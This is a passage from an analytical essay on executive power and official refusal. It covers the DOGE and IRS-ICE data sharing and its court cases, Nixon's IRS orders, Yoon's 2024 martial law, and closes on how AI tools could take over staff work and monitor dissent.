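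Tax records have stricter protection, which covers everyone who files a return. The executive branch controlled access to them until 1976, when Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code to make returns confidential except where a statute allows disclosure. The exception at issue here lets the IRS help with criminal investigations unrelated to tax. Talwani (2026) explains in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* that the head of the requesting agency or one of a few other senior officials must write to the IRS with the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years concerned, the criminal statute and the reason the information is relevant. The IRS may give the information only to employees "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, who may use it for nothing else. To find a fugitive, investigators can instead ask a judge, but they need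 a felony arrest warrant first.

An agency must therefore have a person's address before it can ask for one. That makes some sense for identifying a known suspect in the tax records, but it is very awkward for an agency that wants to find people.

### "Full and prompt access"

Executive Order 14243 required agency heads to give officials chosen by them or the president "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. The stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse. There is a good case for that, since the Government Accountability Office estimated improper federal payments at about $162 billion for 2024, and comparing agencies' records would catch some of them. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind or change guidance that prevented sharing. The order also required "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

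The order uses the phrase "to the maximum extent consistent with law" four times. A president cannot repeal section 6103, and the clause leaves it in force. But under Executive Order 14215, the attorney general's reading of what is consistent with law prevails inside the executive branch. The clause also does not protect an agency's internal rules. The IRS manual had told staff to reject requests for addresses alone. Talwani notes that a revision on 17 April 2025, four weeks after the order, removed an earlier statement of that rule, although by then the IRS had also signed an agreement with ICE that conflicted with it.

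DOGE had already been gaining access to agency data for two months. Trump created it on his first day in office by renaming the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit, and told each agency head to set up a DOGE team of at least four people. Agencies hired the team members or borrowed them from elsewhere in government. This mattered legally because the Privacy Act has an exception for an agency's own employees. A White House aide would have needed another exception to get Treasury records, but once the aide had a Treasury post, the government could argue that the job required the records.

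### The Treasury and Social Security

The Treasury's payment systems send out more than five trillion dollars a year, including pensions, salaries and grants. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the career official in charge of them, resisted giving DOGE access and left. Scott Bessent, the new Treasury secretary, approved it, and the DOGE team had access within about two weeks of the inauguration. The Treasury had described the access as read-only, but later told a court that it had mistakenly given one team member permission to change records in one system for a brief period.

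Nineteen states sued in New York, where a judge blocked the access in February and eased the ban in the spring after the Treasury trained and vetted the staff. In a separate case in Washington, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused to block the access, a ruling mentioned in Bloomberg Government's *DHS Access to IRS Taxpayer Info Blocked in Federal Court*. She saw no likely irreparable harm as long as the records stayed with government employees who had a duty to keep them confidential.

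Social Security holds the earnings, bank details and often the medical records of almost everyone in the country. In March 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander, in Maryland, stopped the agency's DOGE team from seeing records that identified people, and called the project a "fishing expedition" for fraud. Her injunction still allowed trained staff to use anonymised data. On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended the injunction in a short unsigned order, so the team could work with the full records while the case continued. Justice Jackson dissented, objecting that staff would see the records before any court had finally decided whether they were entitled to do so.

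In January 2026 the government corrected what it had told the Maryland court. Members of the team had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, and the agency could not determine what was on it. One member had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to check voter rolls. The Supreme Court's order had been in force for seven months when the government made the correction.

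At both agencies, the database did not stop the newcomers once the agency gave them accounts. These cases are less informative about joined tasks, because each team at first needed only the records of the agency it had entered. Work to link records across agencies came later. ProPublica described work by DOGE and the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, on a citizenship database that links Social Security and immigration records. A plaintiffs' filing in *Community Economic Development Center of SEMA v. Bessent* (2026) quotes Social Security's confirmation that it was building a "technical connection" to send data to ICE.

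### Three requests for addresses

ICE asked the IRS for help three times in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the requests in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), relying mostly on internal emails that the government had to produce in court.

| Request | People | What ICE wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 700,000 | Addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and internet data | IRS refused |
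| Mid-June | Over 7 million | The newest addresses for its "full alien population" | IRS refused |
| 27 June | About 1.28 million | Last known addresses | IRS sent 47,289 on 7 August |

In late March, a senior ICE official suggested that Homeland Security send the IRS names and states, and that the IRS return the address of everyone who matched. According to ProPublica, the IRS lawyers were stunned and feared prosecution, since unauthorised disclosure of tax information is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Several officials in the legal, technology and privacy offices left around then.

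Staying more than 90 days after a final removal order can be a crime, so ICE could fit its purpose to the statute by describing the people on its list as subjects of criminal investigations. Homeland Security and the Treasury signed an agreement on that basis on 7 April, and the acting IRS commissioner, Melanie Krause, resigned in protest. The agreement repeated the statute's conditions, including the requirement that ICE supply an address.

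The June request for seven million people did not meet most of those conditions. An ICE official wrote that its "primary goal" was to enrich the agency's own data. The administration had chosen Andrew De Mello as the IRS's acting general counsel because it expected him to be more willing than his predecessor, but he refused the request. He was out of his job on 27 June, the day the third request arrived. Treasury officials then told IRS staff to bypass the lawyer who was reviewing it and ask a different official, who approved it the same day.

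The transfer came 170 days after the first request. Arguments about what the law allowed took up most of the first 129 days, and testing and sending the data took up the other 41. The division is rough, because the agencies also discussed file formats in the spring and engineers were designing the system before the approval came. Still, the legal arguments seem to have delayed ICE about three times as long as the engineering did. The command view predicts this, because the technical work went ahead once somebody had replaced the person who objected.

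The IRS also had a security rule that should have delayed the transfer. The IRS reviews agencies that receive tax data, and ICE had not fixed the problems found in its November 2023 review. ICE then missed three deadlines for a plan to correct them, according to *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). In July 2025, ICE filed a plan with no completion dates. The IRS sent the addresses the next month.

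### What the matching script checked

The IRS could not review 1.28 million requests by hand, so its engineers wrote a program to compare ICE's file with tax records. According to former officials, past requests for tax data rarely covered more than a dozen people.

The program first checked that the address field contained a number of five or nine digits, which it treated as a postal code. If ICE had supplied a taxpayer number (usually a Social Security number, or a substitute that the IRS issues to people who cannot get one), the program compared the number and the name with IRS records. If both matched and the tax account had recent activity, it sent ICE the last address on file without comparing it with the one ICE had given. If ICE had not supplied a taxpayer number, the name and address both had to match exactly.

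TIGTA illustrated the errors with invented examples. In these, ICE's file lists John Michael Doe with a correct taxpayer number and the address "FAILED TO PROVIDE NONE, TX, 000010000". The program accepts this as an address because it contains nine digits. If the IRS also has him as John Michael Doe, ICE receives his home address. If the IRS has him as Johnmichael Doe, the match fails because of the missing space. On the other route, "AVENUE" did not match "AVE", and "AVE" did not match "AVE." with a full stop.

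Another weakness was that the program relied on ICE's unverified claims about the criminal investigations. ICE named a single employee as personally and directly engaged in all 1.28 million of them. Spending one minute on each case would have taken that employee more than ten years of full-time work.

Here poor technical fit kept ICE from getting data on some people it was entitled to ask about, and it released addresses that the law required the IRS to withhold. On the dispersal view, a bad fit makes an order slower or less complete, but officials under pressure to deliver can accept a bad fit, which then harms the people in the records. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Sharing Taxpayer Info With ICE Is a Data Governance Issue* argues that crude matching rules protect privacy only crudely, because the legal exception widens whenever the program lets a malformed record through.

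An engineer told ProPublica that changing a single parameter would make the system return information beyond addresses, including a person's employer and family relationships.

### Why so few people matched

The 47,289 addresses were 3.7 per cent of the number ICE requested. They correspond to about 46,965 people, since some people appeared more than once. FedScoop's *IRS broke the law more than 40K times by sharing addresses* reports that 42,695 of the addresses came through taxpayer numbers and 4,594 through names and addresses.

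More than 1.2 million records therefore produced no match. TIGTA looked for examples of failed matches but did not count them by cause, so nobody outside the IRS can say exactly how many failed for each reason. There were at least three reasons: some records about the same person differed, some people had no recent tax account to match, and the law requires ICE to supply an address.

The rule probably explains little of the shortfall within the 1.28 million. The program enforced it so loosely that "REFUSED TO PROVIDE U.S. ADDRESS" could pass. The rule could have excluded large numbers only if ICE had left the address field empty, or without any digits that looked like a postal code, for hundreds of thousands of people. That is unlikely, because the IRS had just rejected ICE's previous file as incomplete. The program did need a matching address for people without taxpayer numbers, but it would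 have needed some second detail to distinguish people with the same name whatever the law said. Most of the loss therefore came from mismatched records and people whom the IRS could not have found anyway.

The law had a much larger effect before the program ran. The IRS's objections cut the request from about 7.3 million people to 1.28 million. They also ruled out the proposal to match on name and state, which would have returned far more addresses, many of them for the wrong people.

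If the IRS had applied the address rule properly, the yield would have been lower still, though how much lower depends on what "properly" means. The IRS estimated that less than 5 per cent of the 47,289 rested on incomplete or insufficient addresses. Removing those would leave a yield of about 3.5 per cent. But if the IRS had released only the records it matched by address, the yield would have been 4,594, or 0.36 per cent. Those records would also have been of limited use to ICE, because a match only confirms that the address ICE already has is current.

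Mismatched formats are the easiest of these obstacles to remove. A language model can match "AVENUE" with "AVE", and even a slightly better script could have done so. A program that accepts looser matches would also link more of the wrong people. It would have to guess whether John Doe and Johnmichael Doe are the same man, but guessing would not slow the government down.

### Two cases with opposite results

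The rulings on the exchange look contradictory because the plaintiffs challenged different things. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, immigrant groups sued in March 2025, before the IRS had sent anything. Their case concerned the agreement itself, and in May a judge refused to block it. The D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal on 24 February 2026.

The groups argued that the statute did not allow requests for addresses alone. The IRS had long read it that way, reasoning that an agency required to supply an address cannot be asking for one. Talwani cites a 1982 White House memo that supports this reading, which explained that Congress had changed the law so that the IRS could include a name and address when it disclosed other information. But Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, relied on the statute's text, which does not give a taxpayer's identity, including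 the mailing address, the strongest protection. Investigators can therefore get an address without a court order if their request is valid. Edwards also treated the agreement as a policy statement with no legal force of its own, and expressly did not rule on anything the agencies had done since signing it.

The other case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*, dealt with what they had done. On 21 November 2025, Judge Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing policy and barred further disclosures that did not strictly follow section 6103. She found that the IRS had probably broken the law by accepting one employee for all those investigations, and that it had abandoned decades of strict confidentiality without explanation.

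The Center, which helps low-income people with their taxes, had standing to sue partly because clients had stopped coming. It held about a tenth as many events as the year before, and its cases involving immigrants with IRS-issued taxpayer numbers fell from fourteen to one. People who feared a match stayed away whether or not the program would have matched them, so the damage did not depend on how many addresses it found.

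ICE was not a party to the Washington case, so the judge could not order it to stop using the addresses. She could only tell Bessent, then also acting IRS commissioner, to inform ICE of her finding that the transfer was probably unlawful. On 5 February 2026 Judge Talwani, in Massachusetts, directly forbade ICE and Homeland Security to view, copy or act on the data.

Six days later the IRS admitted the problem with incomplete addresses. TIGTA had raised it in November and December, and the Treasury had told Homeland Security about it on 23 January. Kollar-Kotelly wondered why the court did not hear of it until 11 February and said the delay could suggest bad faith, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 26 February she concluded that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, once for every address it released using a taxpayer number without checking the address ICE had supplied.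 Law&Crime's *'A substantial issue'* quotes her view that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received a reply.

The judge's count of 42,695 includes every disclosure made without the required check. The IRS's figure of under 5 per cent, or at most about 2,400, includes only those where a check would have found an obviously defective address.

The D.C. Circuit upheld Kollar-Kotelly's injunction on 8 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the program "merely checks whether ICE supplied five or nine digits" and did not limit the addresses to people engaged in an investigation, according to Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*. The decision is consistent with the February ruling because the program departed from the agreement's terms, which made it a separate action that a court could review, according to the Congressional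 Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). Judge Patricia Millett, who joined both decisions, called the IRS's admission the "rubber meets the road document" at the hearing in the second case, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

### After the data had moved

Kollar-Kotelly's order came 106 days after the IRS sent the addresses, and Talwani's came 182 days after. Until Talwani's order, no injunction stopped ICE from using them. A court can bar further use of the addresses, but it cannot make an officer forget them or undo a deportation. In February 2026, eight senators asked whether anyone on the list had been questioned, arrested, detained or deported, according to Shaw's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Error Admission Sparks Congressional, Legal Backlash*.

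The judges were late partly because they needed evidence of what the IRS was actually doing. When the *Centro* groups asked for an injunction in the spring of 2025, they could challenge only an agreement, whose text required the agencies to follow the statute. The Center for Taxpayer Rights had sued in February, but it did not ask the judge to stop the sharing with ICE until 20 August, after the transfer had provided that evidence. Technical delay gives a court more time only if somebody can show the court what the engineers are building. The IRS kept details of the project out of its regular communications, and the public learned of the blueprint from a leak to ProPublica in July. The memorandum about critics would probably be at least as secret.

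The injunctions stopped the exchange from growing. The IRS reported no further transfers under the agreement, and the system its engineers meant to run on demand has produced one confirmed batch. In the opinion, Pillard also warned IRS staff of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, so anyone who approves another batch will find it harder to claim an honest mistake. The government has appealed Talwani's order, and the appeals court in Boston scheduled the argument for 7 October 2026.

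Meanwhile, ICE has looked for data that section 6103 does not protect. In June 2026 it agreed to subscribe to a private company's data on the taxpayer numbers that the IRS issues to people without Social Security numbers, according to a Politico report excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026). ICE said it wanted the numbers for fraud investigations, while critics called the subscription a way around the court orders. Taxpayer numbers produced nine in ten of the matches in 2025, so if the courts ever allow another request, ICE's file should match the IRS's records better than the last one did.

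## When do officials and soldiers refuse, and does refusal stop an order?

Lawyers at the IRS held up ICE's requests for 129 days, until Treasury officials told staff to bypass the lawyer still reviewing the third request. A president can usually get around people who refuse, so the effect of a refusal depends on how long it lasts and what happens in the meantime.

### Refusing, stalling, leaking and resigning

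An official who objects to an order has roughly four options, and many people combine them.

- Open refusal: the official says no and stays in the job. The president must then give up or dismiss somebody, and may have to explain why.
- Delay: the official agrees but asks for legal opinions, works slowly or does the job badly. Superiors find this hard to punish because it looks like ordinary slowness. It also gives no warning to anyone outside.
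- Leaking: the official tells a journalist, a legislator or a court. This stops nobody from carrying out the order, but it brings in people whom the president cannot dismiss.
- Resignation: the official leaves. A senior person who explains the reason can cause a scandal, while one who goes quietly frees the post for somebody more willing.

Leaks tend to come late. The Lawfare scholars list scandals that became public only because employees spoke up, including the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison. Newspapers first reported the My Lai killings about twenty months after they happened.

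### Two orders from Nixon

President Nixon wanted the Internal Revenue Service to pursue his opponents. Its commissioner, Randolph Thrower, objected to White House pressure and lost the job in early 1971. In a recorded conversation that May, Nixon said he wanted a ruthless successor who would show him any tax return he asked for and go after his enemies but not his friends.

The new IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, disappointed Nixon. On 11 September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Walters a list of about 490 staff and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that autumn's election, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe and later gave it to a congressional committee, whose staff found no sign that the IRS had acted on it.

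Nixon could have fired both men, but he would have had to explain himself eight weeks before an election, and the plan depended on secrecy. The power to remove officials is much less useful to a president who has to hide his reasons for using it.

The IRS did not resist everything, however. In 1969, after prodding from the White House, it set up a unit that collected files on more than 11,000 activists and organisations. A later commissioner closed the unit in 1973. Staff who would not audit a list of Democrats had apparently been willing to compile files, which is also the first task staff would have under the memorandum about critics.

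Nixon's other order was public from the start. On Saturday 20 October 1973 he told the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding recordings of White House conversations. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, so he refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next in line, Robert Bork, had made no such promise and dismissed Cox that evening, so the two refusals delayed Nixon by a few hours.

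But the "Saturday Night Massacre" badly damaged Nixon. Hundreds of thousands of people sent telegrams to Washington, members of the House introduced impeachment resolutions, and within three days Nixon agreed to hand over the recordings Cox had wanted. A new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, took office with stronger protection against dismissal. He sued for more recordings and won in the Supreme Court in July 1974, about two weeks before Nixon resigned. Richardson and Ruckelshaus could not save Cox's job, but their departure made it very hard for Nixon to present the dismissal as routine.

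### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president commands the armed forces and appoints the defence minister. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, accusing the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of working against the state. A majority of the Assembly's 300 members can end martial law under the constitution, so Yoon had to keep the number voting to end it below 151.

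| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:23 | Yoon begins a television address and declares martial law |
| 22:30 | The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, gives commanders their orders by video and threatens to punish disobedience |
| 22:46 | A colonel refuses to let special forces' helicopters fly over Seoul |
| 22:53 | Yoon telephones Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, and tells him to help arrest politicians |
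| 23:04 | Police have blocked the Assembly's gates, and lawmakers start climbing the fence |
| 23:25 | The martial law commander bans all political activity |
| 23:40 | Helicopters reach the Assembly |
| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 00:48 | The Assembly opens an emergency session |
| By 00:50 | Yoon orders two commanders to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out |
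| 01:02 | All 190 lawmakers present vote to end martial law |
| 01:11 | The troops start to withdraw |
| 04:30 | The cabinet lifts martial law |

The colonel, Kim Moon-sang, controlled the airspace, but the helicopters were carrying another command's troops. He refused the helicopters entry three times because the callers would not clearly state their purpose, delaying them by about 40 minutes, according to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. Soldiers entered the main building 26 minutes before the vote. Had they arrived 40 minutes earlier, they would have been inside almost an hour before the session opened.

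This is good evidence for one part of the dispersal view, because one command needed another's permission for an operation. But the two commands had separate authority, not incompatible technology, and the first command eventually got permission.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says South Korean commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The trials suggest that much of the resistance came from lower ranks. Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, said "Yes" to Yoon's repeated instructions to bring the lawmakers out. When he then asked his subordinates whether it was possible, they told him it was hard enough just to get in, The Korea Times (2024) reported. About 40 of his 200 soldiers entered the grounds, and none entered the main building. Another officer told his troops to stop before a bridge leading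 to the Assembly.

Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, said he judged the order to drag lawmakers out illegal and kept his men from entering the chamber. A Seoul court still convicted him in September 2026 for sending them to the Assembly. The same court gave Lee some credit for telling his troops to go unarmed, but it attributed the lack of violence to passive field officers and soldiers and to citizens who resisted, according to Choi Ki-chul's court report for iNews24 (2026). The Constitutional Court had reached a similar view in its verdict removing Yoon from office, translated as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025). It also found that the police chief had ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. His lawyer claims in Asia Business Daily's *Jo Ji-ho's Side* that he defied Yoon three times, but officials have good reason to exaggerate their defiance once a plot has failed.

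Yoon also sent troops to the National Election Commission to examine its computers for evidence of a supposed fraud. Military lawyers objected to seizing the servers, and some soldiers stopped at rest areas on the way. Others ate instant noodles in a nearby convenience store until the Assembly had voted, according to a lawmaker quoted by The Korea Times (2024). Soldiers who got in filmed the equipment and took the staff's phones, but nobody removed a server. Keeping the commission's computers separate helped because someone had to drive to the building and carry the machines out, whereas a president with a log-in to the same records would not have needed soldiers.

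The Assembly's vote seems to have made soldiers across the army more willing to refuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, soldiers backed down when legislators told them the result. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yonghyun Asked, "Can Troops Be Redeployed?"* reports that the defence minister still asked whether troops could return to the election commission, and the military leadership answered that it would be difficult. In the earlier arithmetic, an order to many agencies was most likely to fail if everyone became more willing to refuse at once.

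Yoon dismissed Hong, the intelligence official who had refused to help with the arrests. Three days after the declaration, Hong told the Assembly whose names were on the arrest list.

### Punishment afterwards

In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty on appeal (The Korea Times, 2026, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*), and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027 (*Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, EconoTimes, 2026).

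Yoon has other convictions. In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in the first martial-law case to reach it (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December an appeals court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). He won one case, on a perjury charge.

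In September, five military commanders received prison terms of nine to 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kwak's was the shortest, partly because he had cooperated with investigators. In October, a court acquitted two former generals accused of helping to plan martial law, according to The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026). The defence ministry has also honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025).

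A South Korean officer who receives such an order will therefore know that obeying can mean prison. American officials have less to fear. A president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

### Who leaves, who resists and who complies

Research suggests that the civil servants most likely to object are also among the most likely to leave. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis studied federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career staff left at higher rates after a change of president, especially from agencies whose views differed from the new president's. Some lower-ranking managers may have stayed in the hope of being promoted into the vacancies.

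Most career staff stay, though. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data. Political appointees changed with the party in power, but the civil service showed no such cycle. Many officials therefore worked under presidents they presumably had not voted for. Cost overruns on contracts these officials oversaw were about 8 per cent larger than the average overrun. The researchers attribute this mainly to low morale, not to deliberate obstruction.

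Some officials say they would go further. Schuster and colleagues surveyed well over a thousand public servants in Brazil about how they would respond to superiors who acted against the public interest. Those most committed to public service were more willing to object and to sabotage their superiors' policies. Answering a survey carries no risk, however, and officials behave differently when they could lose their jobs. Brierley surveyed 864 officials in 80 local governments in Ghana and found them more likely to help politicians with corruption when they thought politicians had more control over their careers. Politicians threatened to transfer officials who would not cooperate.

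Ambition, like fear, can make people obey. Scharpf and Gläßel examined the records of all 4,287 army officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983. Officers who had done badly early in their careers, and risked discharge, were more likely to join the secret police. A president looking for replacements may not need people who believe in the orders if enough people in the organisation have been passed over for promotion.

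Officials also watch what their colleagues do. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be increasingly painful electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, only four of 40 reached that level. But when somebody else pressed the switch and the volunteer had only a supporting task, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Critics doubt that every volunteer believed the shocks were real, and a laboratory differs greatly from a government office. Still, the last result is a problem for the dispersal view, because twenty agencies with twenty systems divide an order into many supporting tasks, and each person may feel that the harm happens elsewhere.

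### How easily can a president replace people now?

In February 2025 a senior Justice Department official told Danielle Sassoon, the acting federal prosecutor in Manhattan, to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. The official argued that the case was distracting Adams from helping with immigration enforcement. Sassoon called this a trade of leniency for political help and resigned. At least seven prosecutors left over the order, but within four days the department found one willing to sign the request to dismiss the case, reportedly to spare his colleagues. The department had asked to be able to bring the charges back, but in April the judge dismissed them permanently so that it could not hold them over Adams.

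The more people are willing to refuse, the more dismissals a president needs. If each candidate for a post refuses with probability q, independently of the others, he must dismiss an average of q/(1 − q) people for each post before he finds one who complies. For the sixty posts in the earlier example, a 20 per cent chance of refusal means about 15 dismissals. At 50 per cent it means 60, and at 90 per cent it means 540. If the president has time to fill the same post ten times and the tenth appointee complies, the nine earlier refusals only delay the order.

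The time each dismissal takes therefore matters a lot. An ordinary career employee normally gets 30 days' notice, a chance to reply and an appeal to an outside board. In January 2025 Trump revived a plan from his first term for a new job category, now called Schedule Policy/Career, in which career staff who influence policy lose these protections. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, expects the category to cover about 50,000 posts, roughly 2 per cent of the workforce. Its final rule took effect on 9 March 2026, but a post moves into the category only when the president signs a further order. Unions have sued to overturn the rule, and *Slaughter* left open how far Congress may protect career staff.

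The change also affects employees' right to refuse unlawful orders. One statute forbids agencies to punish an employee for disobeying an order that would require breaking the law, but it does not cover posts excluded from the ordinary civil service because they involve making policy. Trump's executive order tells agencies to write their own equivalent rules for those posts. An agency head who gave an unlawful order would then be responsible for enforcing the rule against punishing employees who refused it. At the loan agency, the new category might include the chief information officer or the senior lawyers but probably not the database administrator.

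Agencies can reassign an employee or place them on leave the same day, so they do not always need to dismiss anyone. They also choose the replacements, and in May 2025 OPM told them to ask job applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders.

A president can also remove the people a reluctant official would turn to for help. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that he had broken the law. She did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. But the offices continue to work, and the tax inspector general later exposed the errors in the addresses sent to ICE.

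In February 2025 Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the army and the air force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether an order is legal. A soldier has a duty to refuse an order only if it is clearly illegal, so a more permissive lawyer can leave the soldier with little choice but to obey.

By the Office of Personnel Management's count, about 317,000 people left the federal government in 2025 and 68,000 joined it. Many left because the administration offered to pay them to go, so the total is a poor measure of protest. But some offices that deal with civil liberties have changed considerably, including the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which lost well over half its lawyers in the first half of that year.

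### When obstruction harms democracy

Supporters of the new job category argue that unelected staff have no right to defeat policies that voters chose, and some officials have done so. James Jeffrey, who was Trump's envoy for Syria, said in a 2020 interview that his team had played "shell games" to hide from their leaders how many American troops remained there. Trump wanted the troops out, and a commander in chief may lawfully withdraw them. Voters who supported the withdrawal could not have known that officials were preventing it. James Sherk, who helped design the forerunner of Schedule Policy/Career, has collected other examples, including Justice Department lawyers who refused to work on a discrimination case against Yale.

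The contract overruns strengthen this argument. Nobody had asked those officials to do anything unlawful, but the government still worked less well under a president they opposed.

Jeffrey's team and the soldiers in the convenience store both frustrated an order without openly refusing it. The soldiers were right because Yoon's order was unlawful. But subordinates have to judge for themselves whether an order is lawful, often quickly and without all the facts. The American statute protects only those who refuse an order that would actually have broken the law, and an employee who guesses wrong can lose the job. Even reminding soldiers that they can refuse illegal orders has become contentious. When six members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or the intelligence services did so in November 2025, Trump accused them of sedition.

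When an order is doubtful, open refusal and resignation are easier to defend than secret delay, because the president can still have someone else carry out a lawful policy and the public can judge who was right. The Adams case worked roughly this way, since the department got its dismissal and the judge had the prosecutors' objections before him. Secret delay is much harder to justify unless the order is plainly illegal and there is no time to go to a court or legislature, as happened at the Assembly in Seoul.

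### When refusal blocks an order and when it only delays it

Yoon's order failed because it had a deadline. A forty-minute delay would have mattered little if he could have tried again the next day, but once the Assembly had voted, its members had a legal decision to show the soldiers. Delay blocks an order when someone with the power to stop it acts before the delay ends.

Nixon's plan to audit McGovern's supporters had no such deadline. It failed because the officials who refused were senior enough that dismissing them would have drawn attention to the plan. Such refusal can last indefinitely, but it protects people only while the president fears publicity. It also depends on the official's rank, since a president can often reassign a junior administrator without anyone outside the agency noticing.

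The orders to dismiss Cox, drop the case against Adams and send addresses to ICE did not have to be carried out immediately, and each needed only one willing person to complete the last step. In such cases refusal delays the order by hours, days or months, and its main value is often the evidence it leaves for courts and legislators.

The memorandum about critics could also be delayed. If the head of the tax service refused, as Walters did, and the president dared not dismiss them, the order could be stopped at that agency. But the refusal would not protect a farmer from the loan agency, and the president needs only a few agencies to comply. Refusal at one agency helps people dealing with other agencies mainly if officials there hear about it and refuse too, or if a court hears about it and acts. For that, the person refusing has to say so publicly, which many of the soldiers in Seoul never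 had to do.

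## What is left of human refusal if AI does the staff's work?

Johnnie Walters defeated Nixon's plan by locking a list in his safe, which worked only because the audits could not start without the tax service's staff. If the White House could have sent the list to a program that opened audits by itself, locking it away would not have stopped them. The prosecutors in the Adams case and the soldiers in Seoul were also able to refuse only because they were needed to carry out the orders. Several legal scholars expect AI to take over much of that work.

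### The president's preferences as software

Rozenshtein's lecture lists five ways AI could enlarge presidential power, and the one that bears on refusal is control over the staff. He imagines a model he calls TrumpGPT, which engineers train on the president's speeches, executive orders, signing statements and social-media posts and keep up to date. The model would approximate the president's judgement, and the White House could copy it to any office.

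Agencies would then have to submit their work to the model. At the loan agency, an official who drafted new guidance on farm credit would get back an assessment of how well it fitted the president's priorities. In his conversation with Goldsmith, Rozenshtein described this as an oracle that officials must consult before they adopt a policy. He thinks it would have the most effect in the most remote parts of the bureaucracy, where no political appointee now spends time working out what the president wants.

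The model would also supply opinions the president has never formed. Rozenshtein estimates that even a president who loves detail can follow only 20 or 30 big issues, leaving officials to decide the rest. A model could infer his position on a wetlands permit rule from what he has said about energy, or his position on organic food labelling from his views on farming. To keep it accurate, White House staff would occasionally show him a few of its recent decisions and correct it where he disagreed.

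Such a sample would catch only common errors. If one decision in twenty departs from what the president wants, a sample of twenty has a 36 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. A few people near the president would also have to pick the sample and decide how much weight a ten-year-old speech deserves, so the mechanism moves discretion from the agencies to them more than it abolishes it.

Prediction could even make the memorandum about critics unnecessary. If a president attacks a farmers' union in speech after speech, that hostility enters the training data. The model might then mark down loan applications from the union's members without being told to, and officials would have no memorandum to refuse or leak.

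Finally, the same technology could read the staff's own emails and memos for signs of dissent. Rozenshtein considers this stage partly real already.

### Two mass emails

His example combines two emails that federal employees received in early 2025. By his account, the first asked them to return to the office, accept downsizing, pledge loyalty or resign, and DOGE used Llama 2 to classify the replies. A later email asked them to list the week's accomplishments, and DOGE used AI to judge whether each person's work was essential.

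Sorting replies to the resignation email would have shown DOGE who was leaving, but very little about what anyone thought. OPM's *Original Email to Employees* (2025) told staff who wanted to leave to reply with the single word "Resign", and OPM promised not to review any other reply. The email says that federal workers should be "reliable, loyal, trustworthy", but it doesn't ask for a pledge.

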